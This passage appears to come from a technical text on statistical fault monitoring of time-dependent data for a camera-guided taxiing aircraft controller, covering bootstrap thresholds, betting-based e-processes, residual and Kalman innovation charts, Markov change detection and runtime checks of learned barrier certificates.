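A block bootstrap resamples stretches of consecutive frames, which preserves the dependence within each stretch. The wild bootstrap leaves the frames in order and multiplies each term k(x_i, x_j) in the statistic by W_i·W_j, where W is a random series generated by the computer. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, suggest a simple choice:

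W_t = e^(−1/l)·W_{t−1} + √(1 − e^(−2/l))·ε_t,

where the ε_t are independent standard normal numbers. Neighbouring frames get similar multipliers, so their dependence carries over into the simulated statistics. The length l controls how far apart two frames can be before their multipliers become unrelated.

A test for a difference in means shows why l matters. At φ = 0.9 the long-run variance is 19. On a long record, the multipliers reproduce only 12.9 of this with l = 20 and 17.4 with l = 100. A nominal 5% test therefore has a false-alarm rate of about 11% with l = 20 and 6% with l = 100, compared with 65% for shuffling. A block bootstrap gives about 13% with blocks of 20 frames and 6% with blocks of 100. On a short record, however, too large an l leaves only a few multipliers effectively independent, and the threshold becomes erratic.

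Chwialkowski and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate approaches the nominal level as the number of frames n goes to infinity, provided that l also goes to infinity and l/n goes to zero. The theorem gives no bound for any particular n. It also requires the dependence to fade quickly enough and, for the two-sample test, the reference and new series to be independent of each other. Two adjacent minutes of one run are not independent, and two minutes from different runs are independent only if the runs share no lasting condition.

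The guarantee also covers only one test, at a sample size chosen in advance. If the monitor repeats the test after every frame, the chance of at least one false alarm grows, as it does with ordinary p-values. The monitor could instead test once a minute and divide a 5% false-alarm allowance equally over an hour, which leaves 0.083% for each test. But the threshold would then depend on the extreme tail of the simulated distribution, where an asymptotic approximation is usually least reliable.

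### Interleaved streams

Interleaving lets a sequential test use every frame. The monitor assigns frames to h streams in turn, so that stream 1 gets frames 1, h + 1, 2h + 1 and so on. It runs a separate betting test on each stream and averages the h wealths.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) developed this approach for weather forecasts. If a forecaster predicts three days ahead, the errors of forecasts made on successive days can be dependent, even when the forecasts are as good as possible. Such forecasts guarantee only that an error can't be predicted from the information available three days earlier, when the forecast was made. The bets are therefore fair within each of three streams, and no mixing rate is needed. The same is true of m-dependent data if h is greater than m.

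But the average of the streams is not automatically an e-process. Suppose one stream bets on frame 1 and another on frame 2, and both frames always give the same betting factor, either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. Each stream's expected wealth is 1. If the factor on frame 1 is 0.5, the gambler stops at once with an average wealth of (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, because the second stream's wealth is still 1. If the factor is 1.5, the gambler waits for frame 2 and has an average of 1.5. The expected average on stopping is 1.125, so Ville's inequality no longer applies to it. It exceeds 1 because the gambler can predict the second stream's bet from frame 1 and stop before that stream loses.

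Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, demonstrate a related failure on independent data. They tossed a simulated coin with a 30% chance of heads until it gave five tails in a row, and repeated this 10,000 times. The wealth of a conformal test martingale averaged 1.39 at stopping, because the stopping rule used the tosses, while the martingale is valid only for rules based on its p-values. This does not affect the probability that a single martingale ever reaches its threshold, so a monitor that reads only one stream is safe.

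There are several ways to make the combination valid:

- **Wait for the open bets.** The expected average is at most 1 if the monitor reads another h − 1 frames after deciding to stop and includes them. In the example, counting frame 2 in both cases brings the expected value back to 1. If the average falls below the threshold in the meantime, the guarantee does not cover a second attempt.
- **Raise the threshold.** The monitor can average the highest wealth each stream has reached so far and raise an alarm when this average reaches e·ln(h)/α, where e is 2.718. The PFA is then at most α. For α = 0.01, the threshold is 675 with 12 streams and 1,351 with 144, instead of 100.
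- **Adjust the wealth.** Choe and Ramdas replace each stream's highest wealth m with (m − 1 − ln m)/(ln m)² and average the results, which gives a true e-process. A wealth of 100 becomes 4.5. If all the streams were equal, each would need about 8,100 for the average to reach 100.
- **Discount the open bets.** The monitor can multiply the average by the smallest factor that any open bet could still produce. If a bet can lose nearly everything, as a likelihood ratio for normal scores can, this factor is zero and the test has no power.

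For a monitor that only needs to raise an alarm, the higher threshold usually reduces sensitivity less than the adjustment does, as Choe and Ramdas also note. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends a threshold of this size for weather forecasts with lead times beyond one step. The adjustment is for operators who want a measure of evidence that stays valid whenever they check it.

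Interleaving uses every frame but still loses some information, because the monitor has to average the streams' wealths rather than multiply them. In the weather study, a test of raw temperature forecasts for Helgoland reached a wealth of 10^8 after 37 observations for one-day forecasts, 99 for two-day forecasts and 141 for three-day forecasts. For wind speed, the numbers were 24, 416 and 1,428. Some of this increase may be due to differences in how badly the forecasts were calibrated.

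With many streams, each one is short. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied the method to monthly forecasts up to 12 months ahead. The evaluation period for the euro area had 175 forecasts, or at most 15 in each of 12 streams. The rank-based version uses the first ten forecasts in each stream as a warm-up, leaving at most five to gather evidence.

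On the aircraft, the bets within a stream are only approximately fair, so the mixing penalty applies again. Every frame belongs to some stream, so the penalty for an hour of 36,000 frames is about 36,000·β(h), and keeping it to 0.01 requires h = 144. Each stream then gets a frame every 14.4 seconds. The streams that happen to do best raise the average, which by a rough calculation about offsets the higher threshold. A shift of 1 would still take over two minutes to detect, compared with half a minute for means of 100 frames. Interleaving is better suited to data whose dependence ends after a few steps.

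### Choosing a gap in practice

The reference data also need gaps. A test that ranks new blocks among old ones relies on all of them being nearly independent, so N in the blocking bound includes the reference blocks. The reference blocks must also be the same length as the new ones, because a mean of 100 frames varies less than half as much as a single frame. An hour of calibration gives about 186 means of 100 frames. To flag fewer than one healthy block in 1,000, a monitor needs at least 999 reference blocks, which take 5.4 hours to collect.

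*Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) shows how sensitive calibration is to the spacing. Its bound for a single new score has a term of about 2(n/K)·β(K), where n is the length of the calibration record and K is the spacing within it, and another for the gap before the new score. For an hour of frames with a spacing of 100, the first term is 0.019, nearly twice the target rate of a monitor meant to flag 1% of healthy frames. Increasing the spacing to 120 reduces the term to 0.002.

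Choosing any of these gaps requires knowing the mixing rate, which is difficult to estimate from data. The engineer in the earlier example chose a gap of 153 frames for φ = 0.9. If φ is really 0.92, dependence can add as much as 0.29 to the false-alarm probability, instead of 0.01. At φ = 0.95, which corresponds to halving the gain, the bound exceeds 1 and so provides no guarantee. The engineer must therefore choose the gap for the lowest gain the controller is allowed to use. *Quantile Spectral Analysis for Locally Stationary Time Series* (2014) extends the blocking method to data whose distribution changes over time, as it does with a learning controller. But the blocks then have different distributions even in a healthy loop, and the test has to allow for these differences.

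β(g) can be large even when correlations fade quickly. Suppose each score is half the previous one, plus either 0 or ½ according to a coin toss. The correlation then halves at every step. In binary, though, each toss becomes the first digit and pushes the older digits one place to the right, so every later score still contains all the digits of the earlier ones. One could therefore always tell a real record from a spliced one, and β(g) is 1 at every distance. Chwialkowski and colleagues avoid this problem with a weaker condition, τ-mixing, which measures how far the later values would have to move on average to become independent of the past. In this example, that distance halves at every step. Random noise in a real camera would usually hide the deeper digits, but this is an assumption about the noise that a plot of correlations cannot confirm.

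No gap is long enough to remove the dependence caused by a condition that lasts for the whole run. If a dirty lens adds a constant error that differs from run to run, that error can be estimated from the average of a long early stretch or a long later one. The two estimates agree in a real run but not in a spliced one, so β(g) is again 1 at every distance. Longer blocks make the problem worse. Suppose the constant error accounts for half of the score's variance and the rest has φ = 0.9. If an engineer uses the variation within one run to set a 5% threshold for means of 1,000 frames, the first block will raise a false alarm in 79% of healthy runs.

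If the reference blocks come from the same run, they contain the same constant error, and gaps work again because the rest of the score still mixes. Such a test can detect a lens that gets dirty during the run, but not one that was already dirty when the run began.

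## Removing dependence with a model of the loop

Gaps waste frames because the skipped frames are only partly predictable from the ones before. A monitor that has a model of the loop can instead predict every frame and test the residual, which is the difference between the frame and its prediction. Engineers call this whitening, after white noise, in which no value helps to predict the next. When the model is exactly right, a test designed for independent data can run on the residuals without gaps and keep its full guarantee, including any bound on the PFA. The guarantee no longer holds if the model is even slightly wrong, and errors too small to notice in a plot can multiply the false alarms.

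### Residual charts

For scores from the first-order autoregression, the residual is

e_t = X_t − φX_{t−1}.

In a healthy loop, this is the fresh noise of frame t, with a standard deviation of √(1 − φ²). Once the monitor divides by this standard deviation, the CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 7.35 again has an ARL of 10,000 frames for any value of φ.

The idea entered quality control largely through Alwan and Roberts's *Time-Series Modeling for Statistical Process Control* (1988), which fits a time-series model and draws two charts. The special-cause chart plots the residuals and signals faults, while the common-cause chart plots the fitted values and shows where the process is wandering. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* compares both with ordinary charts on ARMA(1,1) data and also considers putting limits on the common-cause chart to predict quality problems.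 Ellens and colleagues point to a similar whitening step in Basseville and Nikiforov's tests for dependent normal data.

### Including the control input

An autoregression fitted to the aircraft's positions describes the aircraft and the controller together. With a gain of k = 0.5, the engineer finds φ = 0.5 and charts the residual x_{t+1} − 0.5x_t. If someone then lowers the gain to 0.1, the residual becomes 0.4x_t + w_t. Its standard deviation is now 36% larger than designed, so a limit at three standard deviations flags 2.7% of frames instead of 0.27%. A CUSUM is affected much more, because neighbouring residuals now have a correlation of 0.63 and the long-run variance is 25 times the designed value.

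Subtracting the steering command as well removes the problem:

x_{t+1} − x_t − u_t = w_t.

This holds for any command u_t, so retuning the controller does not change the residual's distribution. A test on the residual therefore has the null hypothesis recommended earlier, which does not constrain the policy.

The model must describe the effect of steering correctly, and ordinary records may not reveal that effect. If the controller always applied u_t = −0.5x_t, the predictions x_t + u_t and 0.5x_t agree on every recorded frame, but only the first stays correct if the gain changes. More data from that controller cannot distinguish them, so the engineer needs records at two different gains or calibration runs with small random steering commands added.

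### Kalman filter innovations

The residual above requires the true position. If only the camera's estimates y_t = x_t + v_t are available, the same subtraction gives w_t + v_{t+1} − v_t. Each perception error then enters two successive residuals with opposite signs. If v_t and w_t are independent noise with equal variance, successive residuals have a correlation of −1/3.

A Kalman filter solves this by keeping a running estimate of the position. At each frame it adds the steering command to the last estimate to predict the next camera reading. The reading minus this prediction is the innovation. The filter then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the innovation. With equal noise variances, the best fraction settles at 0.62 and the innovations have a variance of 2.62σ². If the model is exact and both noises are normal, the innovations are independent.

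The simplest alarm uses the squared innovation divided by its variance. For several measurements, this becomes q = νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the vector of innovations and S its covariance matrix. In a healthy loop, q has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measurements. The taxiing network supplies two measurements, the cross-track and heading errors, so the chance that q exceeds a limit c is exp(−c/2). A limit of 18.4 therefore flags one healthy frame in 10,000. This alarm reacts to a large error in any direction, but a CUSUM of the innovations is better at finding small, lasting errors.

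If a steady crosswind starts to push the aircraft sideways by d per frame, the mean innovation is d at first and climbs to 1.62d within a few frames. The standard deviation of an innovation is 1.62σ, so the shift ends up as d/σ standard deviations, the same as if the monitor had perfect positions. Camera noise therefore only delays the signal slightly. A slipped camera mount gives mean innovations of b, 0.38b and 0.15b in the first three frames, so this monitor, as before, can detect a hidden sensor bias only briefly.

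### The conditional probability transform

Subtracting a prediction removes the dependence in the mean, but the spread or shape of the noise may also depend on the past. The conditional probability transform handles all of these together. The monitor computes

U_t = the model's probability, given the past and the control inputs, of an observation no larger than X_t.

If φ = 0.9 and the last score was 1.0, the model predicts a mean of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so a new score of 0.4 gives U_t = 0.13. If the model is right and the observations are continuous, U_t is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever happened before, so the values are independent. When there are several measurements, the monitor transforms them one at a time, each conditional on the ones already transformed.

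The monitor can then apply the betting functions from the conformal tests to U_t, and the wealth is a test martingale even though the frames are not exchangeable. However, the monitor needs a full model of the noise, which rank-based tests do not require.

A flat histogram of U_t does not prove that the model is right. Computing U_t from the long-run distribution of the scores, ignoring the past, would also give uniform values in a healthy loop, but those values would be about as autocorrelated as the scores.

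### How much of a shift remains

If a fault raises the mean score by δ from one frame to the next, the first residual afterwards has a mean of δ. For the next residual, the prediction already contains φδ of the shift, so the mean is only (1 − φ)δ, and it stays there. In units of the residual's standard deviation, the lasting part is

(1 − φ)δ/√(1 − φ²) = δ·√((1 − φ)/(1 + φ)).

For a shift of one standard deviation of the original scores:

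| φ | First residual after the shift | Every later residual | Later residuals worth one independent frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.58 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.23 | 19 |

The last column is the long-run variance from earlier, so the residuals lose as much signal as the raw scores lose in effective sample size. Whitening itself loses no information, because the first score and the residuals together determine the original record. At φ = 0.9, that record contains little information.

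The first residual after the shift is the exception. At φ = 0.9, it carries as much evidence about the shift as the next hundred combined. An upper limit at three standard deviations catches 24% of shifts of size 1 in that frame, and 94% of shifts of size 2. If the limit misses the shift there, detection can take a long time. Chin calls the predictions' adaptation to the fault "forecast recovery".

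Some charts test for the whole pattern of a spike followed by a small lasting shift. In Chin's simulations with φ = 0.9 and an ARL of 500, an optimally tuned EWMA took 29 observations to detect a level shift of four residual standard deviations. A "Cuscore" chart, which weights the residuals by the expected pattern, took 8. For a shift of 1.5 residual standard deviations, the EWMA was slightly faster.

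Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, fitted the pattern at every possible starting time in a moving window. With strong positive autocorrelation and large shifts, this method detected shifts up to about 30 times faster than a CUSUM of the residuals. The best CUSUM allowance was the largest they tried, so an even larger one might have narrowed the gap. For shifts below one standard deviation, CUSUM was generally faster.

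All of these gains occur only when the fault is sudden. If the mean takes ten frames to rise by 1 at φ = 0.9, the spike disappears and no residual has a mean above 0.44 standard deviations.

If the fault is in the disturbance, such as a crosswind that adds d to w_t at every frame, the residual shifts by the full d at once and stays there, while the mean position moves gradually to d/k. With d = σ and k = 0.1, a CUSUM of the residuals takes about 15 frames to raise an alarm. The position eventually shifts by 4.4 of its own standard deviations, and after about 21 frames its mean passes the limit that one healthy frame in 10,000 exceeds. A plain chart of the positions is therefore not much slower than the CUSUM in this case. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation* points out that many industrial faults pass through the same inertia as the ordinary noise. Charts of the raw observations can then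 be effective, depending on how that inertia compares with the size of the disturbance.

### When the model is slightly wrong

A model of the wrong order can leave much of the dependence in place. In the earlier example, half the score's variance comes from the aircraft's position, with φ = 0.9, and half is independent noise. An engineer who fits a first-order autoregression to this score finds a lag-one correlation of 0.45 and charts X_t − 0.45X_{t−1}. Neighbouring residuals have a correlation of −0.11. The correlation is 0.15 two frames apart and falls by 10% with each further frame. These correlations are small, but together they make the long-run variance 3.8 times the residual variance. The ratio is only 3 for raw scores with φ = 0.5.

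Even with the right order, the engineer has to estimate φ. Using φ̂ instead of φ multiplies the long-run standard deviation of the residuals by

(1 − φ̂)/(1 − φ).

If the true autoregressive coefficient is 0.90 but the estimate is 0.87, the standard deviation of a long average of the residuals is 30% larger than the value calculated by assuming they are independent. With limits at three calculated standard deviations, the chance that the average falls outside them rises from 0.27% to 2.1%.

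*Robust Design of Control Charts for Autocorrelated Processes with Model Uncertainty* (Lee, 2004) works through the same error for an EWMA that gives the newest residual a weight of 10%. The model comes from 197 concentration measurements in a chemical process. The standard deviation of a single residual is only 0.24% too large, so the error barely affects a single-frame limit. But the small correlations between residuals persist, which makes the EWMA's standard deviation 15.3% too large and raises its false-alarm probability from 0.27% to 0.93%.

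The steering model has a similar weakness. If each command moves the aircraft only 90% as far as the model predicts, the long-run variance of the residual is 23% too large at any fixed proportional gain.

Lee reports that Adams and Tseng (1998) tested four kinds of chart on residuals with estimation errors. The in-control ARL of the EWMA and CUSUM charts fell drastically when the errors left the residuals positively correlated. Errors in the other direction make a chart signal too rarely. In one of Chin's examples, with a designed ARL of 500, estimating φ as 0.90 gave an ARL of about 610 when the true value was 0.89 and about 900 when it was 0.87.

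Wider control limits are the usual protection. Chin reports that Apley and Lee (2003) found charts with a shorter memory more robust. But those charts may detect small shifts so poorly that it is better to keep the long memory and widen the limits. Lee gives two ways to choose the width, one from the upper end of a confidence interval for the chart's standard deviation and one from its expected variance. He prefers the second because it better balances false alarms and power. Both use approximations that assume the model has the right order and only small errors, so neither gives a strict bound.

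Noise that depends on the state is harder to notice because it can leave the residuals uncorrelated, so that an autocorrelation plot shows nothing wrong. Suppose the residuals have a variance of 0.25 on the smooth half of a runway and 1.75 on the rough half, for an average of 1. If the aircraft stayed on the rough half, a CUSUM designed for an ARL of 10,000 frames would raise a false alarm after about 540 frames on average. The conditional probability transform corrects for the change in variance if its model includes the runway surface.

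The model needs an extra term for conditions that last a whole run. A Kalman filter can estimate the constant error from a dirty lens along with the position, if it has a second sensor to compare with the camera. But the filter then also adapts to a real, lasting camera fault, so the innovations show the fault only until the estimate has adjusted to it.

### Residuals or raw data

Lee finds that residual charts are more robust to modelling errors than charts of the raw data when both use EWMAs with the same memory, contrary to what critics of residual charts have often implied. In the chemical example, the error that raised the residual chart's false-alarm probability to 0.93% raised the raw chart's to 1.34%. The error affects the raw chart too because an engineer needs the same estimate of φ to set its limits.

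A fairer comparison adjusts the memory of each chart until both are equally sensitive to errors in φ. Lee did this with an ARL of 500 and found similar detection times, as one would expect from two charts that use the same information. The residual chart was slightly faster in most cases. For one matched pair of charts at φ = 0.9, a shift of three residual standard deviations took 50 observations to detect with residuals and 53 with raw data.

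The result does not extend to single-observation charts. Zhang (1999), in *Comparisons of Control Charts for Autocorrelated Data*, warns that a chart of individual residuals sometimes detects shifts less well than a chart of the raw observations or an EWMA. Wardell, in *Statistical process control of correlated discrete manufacturing processes*, derived the full run-length distribution of the residual chart after a mean shift, for autoregressions of any order. That distribution is more informative here than the average run length because some shifts trigger an alarm at once and others go unnoticed for a long time.

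### Neural network predictors

A neural network can predict the next frame when no simple equation fits, but its residual is the fresh noise plus the network's error. That error depends on the inputs, which depend on the aircraft's position, so the error changes slowly if the position does.

Even a small error in the network can raise the PFA well above its nominal value. Suppose the error accounts for 5% of the residual variance and has an autocorrelation of 0.9. The long-run variance is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9, and by the earlier exponent formula a betting test with a nominal PFA of 1% has an actual PFA of about 9%. If the error accounts for 10% of the variance, the actual PFA is about 19%. An engineer who looked only at the average squared error, which training reduces, would consider both networks excellent.

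Retuning the controller can again change the residuals, even if the sensor and the aircraft stay the same, because the controller determines which inputs the network receives. A network trained at one gain may have learned 0.5x_t instead of x_t + u_t, and a new gain can take the aircraft to positions that were rare in training.

Residuals from the training data are also a poor basis for limits. If overfitting makes their standard deviation 20% smaller than on new runs, limits at three standard deviations flag 1.6% of healthy frames. The engineer should set the limits from separate healthy runs, at several gains, and measure the long-run variance on those runs. Even an imperfect network helps, since correcting for a factor of 1.9 is much easier than correcting for 19, but the false-alarm rate is then approximate and no longer guaranteed.

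According to Larsen and colleagues, Munoz and others (2017) modelled a first-order autoregression with a neural network and found that CUSUM was the best of three charts for monitoring the network's predictions. A first-order autoregression is about the easiest test for such a network, and we can infer little from it about camera images.

### Learning the law of a Markov chain

Polunchenko and Raghavan assume that the mean and the correlation are known both before and after the change. Even then, the change is hardest to detect at one value of the later correlation. *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (Gulaguli, Singh and Bansal, 2025) covers Markov chains with finitely many possible values and does not require the distribution to be known before or after the change.

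Their test estimates the starting law by counting transitions in a training record that contains no change. For every recent stretch of data, it then compares the number of bits needed under the estimated law with the number used by a general-purpose compressor such as Lempel–Ziv. If the compressor uses sufficiently fewer bits, after a small penalty λ per symbol, the test raises an alarm to signal that the data no longer follow the starting law.

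Gulaguli and colleagues prove a lower bound on the ARL of the form

γ/(c + 2ε₀γ),

where log γ is the alarm threshold, c is a constant that depends on λ and on the accuracy of the estimates, and ε₀ is a bound on the chance that training leaves those estimates outside a chosen tolerance. However high the threshold, this bound never exceeds 1/(2ε₀). With ε₀ = 1% it guarantees at most 50 symbols, and an ARL of 10,000 requires ε₀ below 0.005%. A different proof could probably do better, since a good training record should give a long run however bad the rare failures are.

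In practice the guarantee is asymptotic. The inequality holds at finite thresholds, but c and ε₀ depend on the law, which the engineer does not know, and the detection delay becomes near-optimal only as the threshold and the training record both grow without limit. If the sticky coin's chance of repeating the last toss falls from 0.9 to 0.7, a normal approximation shows that the conditions for an ARL bound of 10,000 require a training record of at least 16,000 tosses.

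The theorem also assumes that the data before and after the change are independent. Aircraft data violate this assumption because an aircraft cannot jump to a new position when a fault begins. Camera scores would also have to be sorted into a finite number of bins, and a binned autoregression is generally no longer a first-order Markov chain. If the data do form such a chain with few states, exact e-processes can bound the PFA without any training record.

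## Tests of one-step conditions that allow any dependence

A residual test needs a model that predicts the next frame correctly. A weaker assumption is enough if the monitor only tests an upper limit on the mean of the next observation, given everything recorded so far. A bet against such a limit keeps its false-alarm guarantee however strongly the frames depend on one another, without needing gaps or an estimate of φ. But the limit must hold in every situation that a healthy aircraft meets, and a limit set from an error rate averaged over calibration runs may fail in some of them.

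### A bet on the next frame

Let X_t be a number between 0 and 1 that the monitor computes from frame t. On the aircraft with the satellite receiver, X_t could be 1 if the network's position estimate is wrong by more than half a metre and 0 otherwise. The conditional null is

E[X_t | everything recorded before X_t] ≤ m, at every frame t.

A marginal null would only limit the average of X_t over all situations. The gambler starts with M_0 = 1 and after t frames holds

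M_t = (1 + λ_1(X_1 − m)) · (1 + λ_2(X_2 − m)) · … · (1 + λ_t(X_t − m)).

The gambler must choose a stake λ_t between 0 and 1/m before seeing X_t. With m = 0.05 and λ_t = 4, an error multiplies the wealth by 4.8 and a correct frame multiplies it by 0.8.

The proof that this test is valid has four steps:

1. Since X_t is at least 0 and λ_t is at most 1/m, each factor is at least 1 − λ_t·m ≥ 0, so the wealth never becomes negative.
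2. Given the past, λ_t is a known number. The expected factor is therefore 1 + λ_t(E[X_t | past] − m), which is at most 1 under the null.
3. Given the past, M_{t−1} is also known. The expected value of M_t is therefore M_{t−1} times the expected factor, which is at most M_{t−1}.
4. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

Step 3 uses only the expected value of one factor given everything before it, so it does not require independence, whereas a proof that averaged each factor separately and multiplied the averages would. The error rate could stay at zero for an hour, rise to 5% when the aircraft drifts to the left and fall again after someone retunes the controller, and the PFA would still be at most α.

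The null rules out clusters of errors. If each error lasts five frames on average, the chance that a wrong frame is followed by another is 80%, so a limit of 5% does not hold even if only 5% of all frames are wrong. The monitor could instead count only the first frame of each error. About 1% of frames would then count, and the limit could hold if new errors begin at a steady rate.

The guarantee is conservative when the true error rate is well below the limit. If the probability of an error never exceeds 2%, the bet with m = 0.05 and λ = 4 has less than a 0.03% chance of ever reaching 100, while the guaranteed bound is 1%.

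The stake affects only how fast the test detects a fault. For errors that are either present or absent, λ = 4 is the best stake if the error rate has risen to 24%, and the wealth then typically passes 100 after about 22 frames. The gambler can also learn the stake from earlier frames. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) average the wealth over all constant stakes, positive and negative, which gives a valid bet whenever the conditional mean equals m. In their simulations with independent data, the null mean was 0.3, the true mean was 0.5 and the threshold was 100,000. The test needed a median of 153 observations for coin tosses but only 28 for values clustered closely around 0.5, because its bets became larger when the data varied less.

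### Restarting the bet at every frame

To form an e-detector, the monitor starts a new bet of this kind at every frame. Let M_{s:t} be the wealth at frame t of the bet that begins at frame s, and let D_t be the sum of these wealths over all s up to t. The alarm sounds when D_t reaches A.

Suppose the monitor stops at some data-dependent frame τ. Whether it is still running at frame s depends only on the frames before s. If it is, the bet that begins there has an expected value of at most 1 when the monitor stops. The bet from frame s therefore contributes at most P(τ ≥ s) to the expected total. Adding this up over all s gives

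E[D_τ] ≤ P(τ ≥ 1) + P(τ ≥ 2) + P(τ ≥ 3) + … = E[τ].

Now let τ be the time of the alarm or frame n, whichever comes first. If the alarm sounds by frame n, D_τ is at least A, so

A · P(alarm by frame n) ≤ E[D_τ] ≤ E[τ] ≤ n.

The probability of a false alarm within n frames is therefore at most n/A. Letting n grow without limit in the same inequality shows that A times the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most the ARL. If an alarm is eventually certain, the ARL is at least A, and otherwise it is infinite. The proof requires only that each bet is fair or unfavourable given the frames before it.

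If all the bets use the same stakes, the monitor needs to store only one number, because D_t = (D_{t−1} + 1)(1 + λ_t(X_t − m)).

Shin and colleagues apply an e-detector for bounded data to the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assume that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the average margin before the change is at most −1. Set to an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. But for the guarantee to hold without independence, the margin expected before each game must be at most −1, even for home games against weak opponents. A bad team with a month of easy games would break this condition without having improved.

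### A change in a two-state Markov chain

When errors come in runs, a Markov chain may describe them better than a fixed limit does. Saha and Ramdas build an e-detector for a chain with two states, 0 and 1, whose transition probabilities are unknown both before and after the change. On the aircraft, state 1 could mean that the current frame has a perception error. The chain has two parameters, the chance p that a 1 follows a 0 and the chance q that a 1 follows a 1. For the sticky coin, p is 0.1 and q is 0.9.

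For each starting frame s, the detector counts the four kinds of transition since then, N_00, N_01, N_10 and N_11, and uses the counts to predict the next state. After state x, its predicted chance of a 1 is

(N_x1 + ½) / (N_x0 + N_x1 + 1).

This prediction is ½ before the first transition from x. If one of the first three transitions from state 0 led to a 1, the prediction after the next 0 is 1.5/4 = 0.375.

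To test a candidate pair (p, q), the detector multiplies the wealth at each step by the predicted probability of the observed outcome, divided by the candidate's probability of it. If the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.375 and the candidate has p = 0.1, a 1 multiplies the wealth by 3.75 and a 0 multiplies it by 0.625/0.9 = 0.69. If the candidate is correct, the expected factor is 0.1 × 3.75 + 0.9 × 0.69 = 1. It is 1 at every step because the candidate's probabilities cancel and the predicted probabilities add up to 1, so the wealth is a test martingale for that candidate.

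For each candidate, the detector adds up the wealths from all starting frames. It raises an alarm when the smallest total over all p and q between κ and 1 − κ reaches A, where κ is a small number chosen in advance. An alarm means that no single candidate explains the whole record. The smallest total can't exceed the total for the true pair, to which the restart proof applies, so the ARL is at least A and the false-alarm probability within n frames is at most n/A. These bounds hold at every finite A without a training record, unlike the guarantee of the compression-based test of Gulaguli and colleagues.

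The guarantee holds only if the true pair is among the candidates. With κ = 0.01, it doesn't cover a good camera on which only one correct frame in 200 is followed by an error. The computation also grows with the record. After an hour at ten frames a second, the detector keeps 36,000 sets of counts and minimises over all of them at every frame. Saha and Ramdas note that dropping some starting frames reduces the computation, and that the test stays valid as long as the resulting statistic never exceeds the full one.

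Saha and Ramdas replace each wealth M with (1 + M)/2, which helps them bound the expected delay but makes false alarms certain. Every bet is then worth at least ½, so the total at frame t is at least t/2 and the alarm must sound by frame 2A. With A = 10,000, a healthy aircraft gets a false alarm within 33 minutes and 20 seconds. An operator who doesn't need the bound on the expected delay can use M itself, which has the same guarantee and doesn't force an alarm.

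The delay theorem requires a long record before the change. Suppose the sticky coin's chance of repeating its last toss falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Each toss then adds about 0.154 units of log-evidence against the old matrix, so for A = 10,000 the theorem gives a delay of about ln 10,000/0.154 = 60 tosses. A rough calculation that also allows for learning the new matrix gives about 130 tosses if 10,000 came before the change. If only 1,000 came before it, the statistic may stop rising before it reaches the threshold, because a repeat chance of around 0.78 fits both parts of the record fairly well. Saha and Ramdas simulated only independent data, but the effect appears there too. For a coin whose chance of heads rose from 0.3 to 0.5 after about 3,500 tosses, a simplified version of their detector had a median delay of 314 tosses, while the first-order formula gives 132.

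No test with a bound on the PFA can avoid this problem, because a very early change looks the same as having the new matrix from the start, which counts as no change. Saha and Ramdas use this to limit the detection probability for independent data, and their argument also applies to the sticky coin. With a PFA of at most 1%, a test that allows both matrices as "no change" has at most a 40% chance of ever detecting a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 that happens after ten tosses.

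### A barrier that must not rise on average

The conditional null can also be the safety condition itself. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. If such a function exists, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most B(x_0), its value at the starting state. Engineers increasingly train neural networks to act as barriers, but training on samples doesn't guarantee that the third condition holds at every state.

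Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test this third condition while the system is running. Their bet is

M_{t+1} = M_t · (1 + λ_t(B(x_{t+1}) − B(x_t))).

The proof is the same as before, with the change in B in place of X_t − m. Since B can fall by at most B(x_t), the stake must not exceed 1/B(x_t). A monitor that always stakes this maximum has a wealth of B(x_t)/B(x_0). The adaptive version sets the stake to the discounted sum of recent changes in B divided by the discounted sum of their squares, capped at the smaller of 100 and 1/B(x_t). If B has recently been falling, the stake is zero.

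Cao and colleagues used three simulated systems:

- **System 1** moves along a line by x_{t+1} = (0.5 + 1.5ξ)·x_t·(1 − x_t²), where ξ is uniform between −1 and 1. The barrier is B = x². The random multiplier has a mean square of exactly 1, so the expected next value is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x² in the safe region between −1 and 1.
- **System 2** is a Van der Pol oscillator in two dimensions, with a polynomial barrier of degree 10 that an optimisation program proved valid. In a second version, an extra input from step 100 onwards makes the certificate invalid.
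- **System 3** is another oscillator, with a neural network as its controller and another as its barrier. The barrier is invalid from the start. At one state its value is at most 0.127, while the expected next value is at least 0.132.

They simulated 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, with α = 5%. With the ordinary threshold of 20, the alarm rates were:

| System | Certificate | Highest rate from any starting point, maximum stake | Highest rate, adaptive stake | Starting points with a rate above 5%, maximum stake | Starting points above 5%, adaptive stake |
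|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valid | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 with extra input | Invalid from step 100 | 100% | 92.0% | 18.1% | 82.1% |
| 3 | Invalid throughout | 69.4% | 96.3% | 24.0% | 79.0% |

Both monitors met their false-alarm guarantee on the valid certificates, although successive states depend strongly on one another. The monitor with the adaptive stake detected the invalid certificates from far more starting points than the one with the maximum stake. In System 2, the barrier falls for many steps before the extra input arrives, and the maximum-stake monitor loses most of its wealth during that time.

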